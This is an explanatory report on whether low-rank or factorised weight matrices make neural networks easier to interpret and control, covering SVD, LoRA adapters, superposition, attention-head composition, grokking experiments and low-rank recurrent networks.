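# Does low-rank or factorised weight structure make neural networks easier to interpret and control?

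## Weights, rank and what the question asks

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. What it does depends on its parameters, or weights, most of which sit in large rectangular tables called weight matrices. Training sets these millions or billions of numbers, and nobody knows what each one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Some matrices have a much simpler form than others, such as low rank, and a network made of these simpler matrices might be easier to understand and correct.

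### Layers and gradients

A layer multiplies a vector x of n numbers (the activations from the previous layer) by a matrix W with m rows and n columns. It passes on the m numbers Wx, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in Wx is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the entry of W in row i and column j is the weight of input j in the i-th sum. Without the nonlinear functions, a stack of layers would multiply out to a single matrix.

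Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is a table of the same shape as W, where each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this table from W, then repeats with more data. The gradient is therefore the learning signal, and gradient descent never changes a weight whose gradient is always zero.

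### Rank, factors and zeros

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass from input to output. Two small matrices show how rank differs from sparsity, which means that most entries are zero.

```
     low rank              sparse
    | 2  4  6 |          | 2  0  0 |
P = | 1  2  3 |      Q = | 0  1  0 |
    | 3  6  9 |          | 0  0  3 |
```

P has rank 1. Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the input affects the output only through the single number x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, and every output is a multiple of (2, 1, 3). For the input (1, 1, 1), that number is 6 and the output is (12, 6, 18). For the input (3, 0, −1), the number is 0 and the output is (0, 0, 0). Q has rank 3, since it maps no nonzero input to zero, but six of its nine entries are zero and each output depends on one input. Low rank would help a reader by limiting how many separate quantities a layer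 can pass on, while sparsity would help by limiting how many connections there are to follow.

P is the product of the column (2, 1, 3) and the row (1, 2, 3), so six numbers are enough to store it. Low-rank factorisation does the same for larger matrices. It writes an m by n matrix W as a product BA, where B is m by r, A is r by n, and r is smaller than both m and n. The layer first computes the r numbers Ax and then multiplies them by B. These r numbers are the layer's bottleneck, because its output depends on the input x only through them. The factors hold r(m + n) numbers, while W holds mn. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 10, that is 20,000 numbers instead of 1,000,000. At rank 500, the factors hold as many numbers as W. The factors are not unique, since doubling A and halving B leaves W unchanged.

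Factorised layers exist mainly to save memory and computation. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2021) points out that computation falls along with storage, from the order of mn to the order of mr + nr. *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kamalakara, Locatelli and colleagues, 2022) likewise gives memory and training time as the attraction. In *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) trained language models from scratch with every matrix outside the embeddings factorised, and their 454-million-parameter model matched an ordinary 780-million-parameter one for the same training compute. None of this work set out to make networks easier to read, so any such benefit would be a by-product.

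The standard tool for an existing matrix W is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits W into a sum of rank-one pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each v is a direction in the input and each u a direction in the output. The v's are perpendicular to one another, as are the u's, and the singular values σ give the sizes of the pieces, largest first. Keeping the first r pieces gives the closest rank-r matrix to W, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. Trained weights are often low-rank only approximately. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 0.1 has rank 3, but dropping the last piece gives a rank-2 matrix with a squared error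 of only 0.01, out of a total of 109.01 for the squared singular values.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activations. A neuron or direction that responds to one describable thing is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

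*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network that compresses five features into two numbers and then recovers them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them, at overlapping angles. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU can filter out some of this interference. The network is itself a factorised layer of rank 2, in which one factor is the transpose of the other. Low rank therefore doesn't rule out superposition, which is a reason to doubt that it makes networks easier to interpret.

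A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out a particular behaviour. The usual way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which means switching parts off and seeing what changes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most of their weights held at zero. In one model, the circuit that closes a string in Python code with the matching quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. They ablated nodes by freezing them at their average activation. Performance on a circuit's task was preserved when they froze everything outside the circuit, but severely harmed when they froze the circuit's own nodes, so those nodes were both sufficient and necessary for the task.

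In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this sharing is linear, so multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the effective connection between them, even when the layers are far apart. They call the entries of the product virtual weights. The term now also covers connections between features, which are found by multiplying the matrices between them.

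### Where the structure enters

Structure can come from a network's architecture, the update made in fine-tuning, a penalty or mask used during training, or a decomposition made after training.

Architecture is the strictest of these, because a layer built as BA can never exceed rank r, whatever the data. Ordinary transformers already contain such layers. Their attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, multiply pairs of thin matrices. Khodak and colleagues count two such products per head, each of rank d/H for a model of width d with H heads. That rank is often 64 or 128, in models whose width can run into the thousands. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are nevertheless polysemantic. A rank limit alone therefore does not give each part a single job.

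Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original matrix W₀ and training only a low-rank addition. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. The trained product BA is called a LoRA adapter. At rank r, an adapter for a d by d matrix has 2dr parameters, where a full update would have d². On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Only the change has low rank, and the sum W₀ + BA generally has as high a rank as W₀. Interpreting the adapter therefore means interpreting the difference between two models, neither of which is any simpler.

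A penalty or mask acts on the training process. Khodak and colleagues found that applying weight decay, a routine penalty on the squared size of the weights, to the two factors of a factorised layer in effect penalises the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours low rank. A mask can act more selectively. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) masked gradients so that chosen data update only chosen parameters. In one experiment they trained a 303-million-parameter language model and, wherever the next word was "California", let gradients through only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that coordinate steered the model towards text about California. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had also become associated with the coordinate, although the mask had never applied to them.

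Decomposition after training searches for simple parts in a network without changing it. The SVD is the oldest way to do this. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into rank-one subcomponents. Unlike the SVD, their method allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and it selects them for their effect on the output. Only a few should matter on any given input, and switching off the others should do no harm, even when an adversarial search picks the worst combination to switch off.

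Balzano and colleagues divide the subject differently, by which object has low rank: weights, adapters, gradients or activations. They also stress that low rank often emerges in training without anyone imposing it. Sorting instead by the stage at which the structure is introduced shows what effects it could have. A rank limit in the architecture changes what the network learns, whereas a decomposition after training can only reveal structure the network already has or impose structure it lacks.

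### The hopeful argument

This report uses four terms to distinguish the possible benefits. Localisation is the degree to which a small, identifiable set of parameters carries a piece of information or receives its gradient. Parameter interpretability means being able to explain what particular weights do, with an explanation that holds up when tested. Behavioural interpretability means being able to predict and explain a model's outputs, including on untried inputs. Controllability means being able to change a chosen behaviour reliably while leaving the others alone.

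In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) offer one test of whether a parameter is interpretable. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The weight passed if restoring it only where the rule held recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not hold recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text. By their strictest count, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The test covers when a weight matters, but not everything the weight does. A weight that passes also would not make the whole model predictable, since one weight among millions determines very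 little of an output.

The argument for structured weights makes three claims: structure localises information, people can read information once it is localised, and they can predict and change what they can read. Each claim is empirical and can be false even if the others are true. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as control, so their definition includes the abilities named in the third claim.

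Low-rank structure may not localise anything that matters. A rank limit caps the number of directions in a weight matrix but doesn't determine what each one represents, and a single fact can be spread across all of them. A component's size is also a poor guide to its importance. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports an experiment that applied the SVD to the change in each weight matrix and kept the 50 largest components. These held about 88% of the total squared size, but the rebuilt model performed at chance, and accuracy began to recover only at around 80 to 100 components.

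Information may be misleading even when its location is known. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The largest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" ran to the fragment "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This is an interference weight, which exists because features share the residual stream's 256 dimensions and does not help the model. Anyone who took it at face value would wrongly conclude that the model uses the rule it suggests.

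Being able to locate or read something in a model is just as uncertain a guide to changing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared causal tracing, a method for finding the layers where a model appears to hold a fact, with the success of edits to those layers. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. Gao and colleagues, however, did predict a model's errors from reading one of their circuits. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so they reasoned that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors in both the full model and the isolated circuit.

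Developers can also control a network without interpreting it. Cloud and colleagues argue that fully understanding a network is unnecessary if developers can govern the mechanisms behind a few safety-critical properties. Removing a LoRA adapter is a simpler example, since subtracting BA from the merged weights restores the original model and nobody has to understand what A or B encodes. However, subtraction removes everything the adapter added, so it cannot drop one behaviour and keep the rest.

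## What the factors of a weight matrix reveal

A layer built as W = BA sends everything it passes on through r bottleneck numbers. Each number is computed by one row of A and multiplies one column of B. The layer's behaviour doesn't determine what these numbers are, which is a problem for a reader who tries to work out what each one means from its row and column.

### Many pairs of factors for one layer

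Take any r by r matrix M that has an inverse. Then

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = B(M⁻¹M)A = BA,

so the factors BM⁻¹ and MA define exactly the same layer as B and A. Every input still produces the same output, but the bottleneck now holds MAx instead of Ax. Doubling A and halving B is the mildest case. A general M also mixes the bottleneck numbers with one another, which does much more harm to a reading.

A 2 by 2 layer is too small to have a reduced rank worth the name, but the arithmetic is the same as in a larger one:

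```
    W           B          A
 | 3  1 |    | 3  1 |   | 1  0 |
 | 1  3 | =  | 1  3 | × | 0  1 |

             | 2  1 |   | 1  1 |
          =  | 2 -1 | × | 1 -1 |
```

The matrix M that converts the upper pair into the lower one has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the upper pair, the bottleneck holds x₁ and x₂. With the lower pair, it holds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The input (1, 0) gives the bottleneck values (1, 0) with the upper pair and (1, 1) with the lower, but the output is (3, 1) with both. Suppose x₁ is high when a text is in French and x₂ is high when it is a question. Someone reading the upper pair would report a French detector and a question detector, while someone reading the lower pair would report one number that is raised by both features and another that is raised by French and lowered by questions. No experiment on the layer's inputs and outputs could settle which reading is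 right.

M has r² entries, so at rank 64 we can vary 4,096 numbers without affecting the layer. If W really has rank r, every alternative factorisation B′A′ comes from such a change. The columns of B and B′ both span the set of outputs that W can produce, so B′ = BN for some invertible N. Then BA = BNA′, and since the columns of B are independent, A = NA′. The layer therefore fixes the r-dimensional space of input directions it responds to and the r-dimensional space of outputs it can produce, but not which axes to use within those spaces. Weight decay on the two factors narrows the choice, because lopsided stretching raises their total squared size, but rotating the bottleneck leaves that total unchanged.

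### Rank one and nonlinear bottlenecks

At rank 1, M is a single nonzero number c, so the column b and row a can only be replaced by b/c and ca. This can change the scale or sign of the bottleneck number, but the weight matrix still fixes the input direction it responds to, although that direction may be impossible to interpret.

That exception doesn't extend to sums of rank-one matrices. A rank-r product is a sum of r rank-one pieces, each a column of B times a row of A, and every choice of M gives a different set of pieces with the same total, so a further rule is needed to select one set. Methods that split trained networks into rank-one parts can use causal effect as that rule. Factorisations of tensors (tables with three or more dimensions) are often unique without one.

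A nonlinear function at the bottleneck removes most of the freedom. In the example, both pairs of factors turn the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), but adding a ReLU between the factors makes their outputs differ. With the upper pair, the ReLU changes the bottleneck from (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the output is (3, 1). With the lower pair, the bottleneck is (0, 2), which the ReLU doesn't change, so the output is still (2, −2). Because the ReLU acts on each number separately, mixing the numbers beforehand changes the result, and in general a reader can only reorder them or rescale each by a positive amount. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make LoRA adapters easier to interpret, by putting a ReLU at the adapter's bottleneck and keeping only the k largest values. That leaves only reordering and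 one positive rescaling shared by all the numbers, since rescaling one alone could change which values are among the k largest.

Fixed axes are necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a bottleneck. Ordinary neurons also have axes fixed by a nonlinearity, yet many of them are polysemantic.

### How the SVD chooses

The SVD selects one factorisation by requiring perpendicular directions and ordering the pieces by size. If all the singular values differ, only the signs remain free. For the matrix W above, the singular values are 4 and 2, and the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1. These match the lower pair, apart from scale. If the rest of the network treats French and questions as separate features, this pair is the less useful description, but the SVD can't account for that because the information is not in W.

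Its choice can also be fragile. Compare two nearly identical matrices:

```
 | 3.01  0    |        | 3     0.01 |
 | 0     2.99 |        | 0.01  3    |
```

Both matrices have singular values 3.01 and 2.99. The left matrix has singular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the right matrix has (1, 1) and (1, −1), again up to length. Changing each entry by 0.01 has rotated the singular directions by 45 degrees. If the two singular values were equal, any two perpendicular directions could serve as the singular directions.

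The size of a singular value is a poor guide to its importance partly because it measures only how much the matrix stretches inputs along one direction, not how often such inputs occur or whether later layers use the result. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of trained transformers with those expected of random matrices and found signs of learning among the smallest values as well as the largest. The directions that departed from randomness overlapped considerably with the main directions of the model's activations, so removing the small components may discard learned structure.

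Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, checked singular directions against real text. They measured each direction's share of the squared size of a layer's output, minus the share of a random direction. In one layer about halfway through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the top singular directions averaged 0.015. When they cut the matrix into blocks of columns and applied the SVD to each block, the average rose to 0.122. The ordinary SVD does better than this comparison suggests, because its average is capped. Their default settings give 36 directions for this layer, and the shares of 36 perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so the average cannot exceed about 0.028. An average of 0.015 would mean that together they account for roughly half of the output's squared size. Directions from different blocks need not be perpendicular,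 so their shares can overlap and add up to more than 1.

### Reading singular vectors as words

The best-known early test of whether singular vectors mean anything in practice had encouraging results. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) studied GPT-2 medium, a language model with 24 blocks and roughly 300 million parameters. Each block contains attention heads and an MLP, a pair of matrices with a nonlinearity between them that processes each position in the text separately. Many of these matrices read from or write to the residual stream, so either their left or their right singular vectors are directions in it. In its last step, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to score every token (a word or word fragment). Millidge and Black multiplied each of these singular vectors by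 the same matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens.

The lists often had a clear theme. In one attention head in block 22, singular vectors picked out writing, recordings, and newspapers and journals. In another, a single direction had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Lists from random matrices had no such themes. By the researchers' estimate, 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks were highly interpretable.

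The failures also followed a pattern. The largest singular vector usually corresponded only to very common or very rare tokens. Most vectors in the first five or so blocks were unreadable, as were most beyond about the hundredth in any MLP. Almost no vectors were readable in the matrices that determine where a head attends. Some vectors clearly mixed several themes, which Millidge and Black took as evidence against the idea that each direction represents one concept.

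Millidge and Black's counts of readable directions are rough. They labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, counting a direction as readable if about 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted a theme. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check the answers. GPT-3 labelled about 40 to 50% of directions as readable in early blocks and 80 to 90% in late ones, which agrees with the hand labels. But in the hand labels, readability rose and then fell along the list of singular vectors, while the GPT-3 labels showed no such pattern. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency and warned that GPT-3 tended to report meanings that weren't there.

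A coherent list may reflect which words occur together rather than any step in the model's processing. A commenter on the post pointed to latent semantic analysis, an old search technique that applies the SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each document. It also produces readable themes, without a neural network. Comparison with random matrices rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the singular vectors are better axes than some rotation of them. Another commenter noted that singular vectors can mix when their singular values are nearly equal. Millidge replied that the values in the head concerned were reasonably well spaced, so mixing was probably not the main effect there.

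Editing the weights tests the lists without relying on anyone's judgement of their themes. Subtracting σuvᵀ from a matrix deletes one singular piece and leaves the others untouched. When Millidge and Black deleted the "fire" piece from a head in block 22, the probability of "fire" after a suitable prompt fell much more than when they deleted other pieces, and deleting the "ice" piece raised that probability. So the lists predicted something about behaviour, but a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour because other heads and MLPs carried out similar processing.

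Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) reached comparable conclusions about image classifiers in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*. They studied convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. They flattened each filter into one row of a matrix, applied the SVD, and looked for images that gave a strong signal along each singular vector. In a small network for handwritten digits, two singular vectors of one layer responded to large black regions, and the top two of a later layer corresponded to an S-curve and a figure eight. They cautioned that images optimised to give a strong signal along a direction can spread that signal across the picture, so they checked these images against real examples.

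A convolutional layer's SVD depends on how the layer is written as a matrix. A convolution can also be written as a huge matrix acting on the whole image, with a copy of each filter for every position. This matrix computes the same outputs, but for one layer of the VGG-16 image network it has 3.21 million singular values, compared with 64 for the flattened version. Praggastis and colleagues preferred the flattened version partly because a measure based on its singular values predicted test accuracy better. In a comment on Millidge and Black's post, Brown added that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable in these networks as well. In VGG-16 it tended to encode fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. Other singular directions were "at times more interpretable" than single neurons.

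Researchers have since applied the method to other matrices. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the unembedding matrix, whose output directions are already lists of token scores. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) proposes using it on MLPs instead of training a second network to interpret the first. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to the attention heads of CLIP, a model of images and text, and pairs the direction each piece reads with the direction it writes.

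### Attention heads as low-rank products

The freedom in the factors matters most for existing models in attention heads, since nearly every language model contains hundreds of them. A head has four thin matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At each position in the text, it multiplies the residual stream x by W_Q to get a query, by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives an attention score, and the scores determine how much of each position's value the head collects. The head then multiplies the collected values by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream.

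Elhage and colleagues showed that the four matrices matter only in pairs. The score between positions i and j is

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ,

so it depends on W_Q and W_K only through the query-key matrix W_QᵀW_K. What the head moves depends only on the output-value matrix W_OW_V. The query-key matrix governs which positions a head draws on and the output-value matrix governs what it copies from them, and the two can be studied separately.

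For any invertible M, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_OM⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged, and a matching change to W_Q and W_K leaves its attention unchanged. The meaning of a single entry in the head's query, such as the seventeenth, therefore can't be determined from the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues noted that the residual stream can also be rotated without changing the model, provided every matrix that reads or writes it is rotated to match. Singular vectors remain useful under this rotation because the unembedding matrix rotates with them, so they still give the same lists of tokens.

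In many newer models, no single matrix W_QᵀW_K describes the attention scores, because rotary position embeddings rotate the queries and keys by amounts that depend on their positions before the dot product. A change of factors preserves the head's behaviour only if it commutes with those rotations, so the head's individual coordinates are somewhat less arbitrary.

### Communication between heads

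An output-value matrix in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768 but has rank 64, so its SVD gives 64 rank-one pieces. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used these pieces to predict which heads pass information to one another. It started from a circuit that earlier researchers had found by running GPT-2 small. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads pass this information to a mover head, which copies names to the output, and make it attend less to "John".

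Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for such links, which divides the size of the product of two heads' matrices by the product of the matrices' sizes. A high score means that the later head is sensitive to directions the earlier one writes. In GPT-2 small, heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. When Merullo and colleagues computed the score separately for each rank-one piece, the links stood out. One piece of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's pieces for the link to the mover head. The duplicate-token head was linked to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its pieces.

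To test whether the pieces affected the model's behaviour, they deleted a piece by setting its singular value to zero, then split the product back into two thin matrices (any split would do) so that the model could run. They measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the piece with the highest composition score from one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, although it had little effect in one of the four inhibition heads. When they kept only the highest-scoring piece in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the piece with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. Starting with the largest piece in each head, as the order of the SVD suggests, would therefore have missed nearly all of this function.

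The important pieces had a simple meaning that a list of tokens would not have revealed. Scaling one of them up or down made the mover head avoid either the first name or the second, whatever the names were, so that piece carried a position rather than a word. Merullo and colleagues then swapped the signal in these directions between prompts that differed only slightly. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name but flipped its answer in only 35% of cases. With a direction optimised for the purpose, the figures were 111.5% and 45.1%, so the directions read from the weights came fairly close to the best possible result for a single direction.

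They then tried the same mechanism on a new task. A prompt lists some objects to buy, then names all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Three inhibition pieces span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of that space steered the mover head to different places in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and broke up, which is consistent with the model's poor performance on long lists. Setting the three pieces to the region for the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. The intervention requires knowing where the right answer is, so it demonstrates control over the mechanism but is not a way to make the model better at the task.

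It is less clear how far the prediction goes beyond what was already known. Starting from one piece of one inhibition head, Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the known circuit from the weights alone, and they found a similar inhibition link in a second model, Pythia-160m. They also found a new link to the mover head from a head that attends to nouns that suit the current verb ("pork" after "eating", but not after "drinking"), but pushing the model along that head's main direction had inconsistent effects. No pieces stood out for links in which an earlier head affects the keys of a later one.

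Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, likewise found separate computations along different singular directions of a single head or MLP. This is puzzling because the SVD requires its directions to be perpendicular, and features in superposition are not. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer an explanation of why it works for query-key matrices. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition, with 20 features in 10 dimensions, and trained the head to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query and another in the key. Without the head, the features formed ten opposed pairs. With it, the two chosen features became perpendicular to all the others, and the query-key matrix had one large singular value whose directions matched those two features.

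Their main theorem shows that this match depends on the other features. For a single pair, the trained matrix has rank 1, but its singular directions are the chosen features multiplied by a correction for correlations among all the features. They match the features exactly if all the features together spread evenly in every direction, or if the chosen features are perpendicular to all the others, as in the experiment. If the overlaps are merely small, the match is approximate. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 relevant features lined up with singular vectors. Each pair had a different target strength, from 26 down to 7, which helps to keep the singular values apart, and 50 dimensions have room for 40 perpendicular directions. Franco and colleagues report that GPT-2 and Pythia match one prediction of the theory, that a head's attention to a given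 pair of tokens should come from only a few singular pieces. This makes the SVD a reasonable first guess for heads that track a few features, but a head that tracks more features than it has dimensions could not give each one its own singular vector.

### Arithmetic that resists truncation

A more sweeping objection is that the useful structure is spread across all the weight matrices rather than contained in individual ones. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu calls learned algorithms "holographic" and argues that no low-rank part of any one matrix contains them, even though training follows a path with few dimensions.

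The evidence comes from small transformers that learned addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Each model trained on half of the 9,409 possible input pairs. The three tasks shared the body of the network, but each had its own output matrix. Xu trained models of three sizes at five strengths of weight decay. The models grokked in all 15 conditions, meaning that they fitted the training pairs early and much later, rather suddenly, began to get unseen pairs right.

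Xu then tried to rebuild each trained model from a compressed version of the change in its weights since the start of training. One method kept only the 64 largest singular components of the change in each matrix of the shared body. The other used the training trajectory. Xu wrote the weights at many training checkpoints as long vectors, subtracted the starting weights from each, and found the main directions along which the results varied. The table gives average accuracy across the three tasks at the weakest and strongest weight decay.

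| Parameters | Weight decay | Each change cut to rank 64 | Five trajectory components | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,000 | 0.1 | 67.3% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 315,000 | 1.0 | 3.5% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 580,000 | 0.1 | 86.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| 580,000 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| 2.2 million | 0.1 | 74.2% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| 2.2 million | 1.0 | 8.2% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

Two to six trajectory components were enough to recover 95% of the full model's accuracy on every task in all 15 conditions. Recovering 99% took 3 to 16 components in most conditions and more than 30 in two. The rank-64 models' accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, which contradicts the figure of about 1% (chance level) in the paper's introduction. These models kept most of the performance under weak weight decay but almost none under strong weight decay, even though the singular values were spread in much the same way.

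So cutting by size can fail badly, and the spread of the singular values doesn't predict when. Xu truncated all the matrices in the shared body at once, 12 in the smallest model and 24 in the others, so their errors could build up. The experiment therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, also in the introduction, that truncating even a single matrix destroys performance. It also doesn't show that no low-rank version would work, because the SVD keeps the largest pieces, which can be very different from the pieces that matter, as in GPT-2's inhibition heads.

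The figures "five components" and "rank 64" are also in different units. A trajectory component is a vector with one entry for every weight it covers. Arranged back into matrices, it is a weighted sum of the changes at many checkpoints, and that sum need not have low rank. Xu reports no ranks for the components, but they are almost certainly full-rank or close to it, since the final changes are spread over so many singular directions. Five components contain five times as many numbers as the weights they rebuild, whereas the rank-64 factors of a 256 by 256 matrix contain half as many numbers as the matrix.

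The components are also built from checkpoints that include weights close to the final ones, which makes the final model easier to recover. If training had moved the weights in a straight line, a single component pointing from start to finish would recover the final model perfectly, however complicated that model was. The success of a few components therefore shows that the weights followed a fairly simple path during training, but it is little evidence about the algorithm the final model learned. A harder test would use components built only from checkpoints before the jump in test accuracy.

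Xu also claims that the three tasks are separate in the model's activations but entangled in its weights. In the supporting experiment, Xu identified the directions in weight space to which one task's loss was most sensitive and removed ten of them from the final weight vector. Removing addition's directions cut accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by at most 1 point. Xu describes this as separation in activation space, but the intervention changed weights. If anything, the result shows that the tasks are partly separable in the weights, along directions that span many matrices.

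Even that result should be discounted somewhat, because damage to addition is expected when the directions are the ones to which addition is most sensitive. The informative part is how little the other tasks suffered. Xu's selectivity index, which is 1 when only the target task suffers, exceeded 0.96 in every condition. Inside the shared body, it was between 0.65 and 0.88. The separate output matrices may explain the difference, since changing the one for addition cannot affect multiplication. The index also measures how the damage is distributed across tasks, not how large it is. A loss of 20 points on addition and 0.1 on the other tasks scores 0.99, although the model retains most of its ability to add.

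## What a low-rank bottleneck does to information

A layer of rank r passes on only r numbers, however large its input. If the task needs at most r variables to pass through the layer, those numbers can compactly describe everything the layer does, and the best examples of this come from theoretical neuroscience. If the task needs more, as in language models, the variables have to share dimensions and become harder to tell apart.

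### A thousand neurons and one variable

A recurrent network feeds its neurons' activity back into the same neurons, so its state keeps changing even without new input. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits. In a common version, neuron i has a state xᵢ and affects other neurons through a nonlinear function φ, such as tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With time in units of the neurons' own decay time, the states follow

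dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ),

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The first term pulls each state towards zero, and the sum is the input from the rest of the network. For 1,000 neurons, that makes 1,000 linked equations and a million connection strengths, and the table J usually gives little idea of what the network will do.

Now suppose that J has rank 1, so that J = mnᵀ/N, where m and n are lists of N numbers, one per neuron. Then Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N, and mᵢ comes out of the sum:

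Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) = mᵢκ, where κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(xⱼ).

Every neuron receives the same number κ, scaled by its own mᵢ. Any part of the state perpendicular to m gets no input and dies away. What remains has the form xᵢ = cmᵢ, and the N equations collapse into one:

dc/dt = −c + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(cmⱼ).

Anyone who knows the single number c knows the state of every neuron.

For example, let every mⱼ be +1 or −1, let n = 2m, and let φ be tanh. Each term in the sum then equals 2 tanh(c), so dc/dt = −c + 2 tanh(c). There is an equilibrium at c = 0, but any small push away from it grows until c settles near 1.915 or −1.915, so the network stores one bit, the direction of the push. With n = 0.5m instead, c decays to zero from any starting point and the network stores nothing. The behaviour depends on how strongly m and n overlap, which a reader can calculate from the weights without running the network.

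An outside input along a fixed direction I adds a second variable, v, a smoothed copy of the input signal. Neuron i then has the state cmᵢ + vIᵢ. Most neurons respond to both the input and the memory, in proportions that differ from neuron to neuron. They are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the network has 1,000 dimensions for only two variables. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws the same distinction, and its examples include perpendicular features that don't line up with neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has run out of dimensions.

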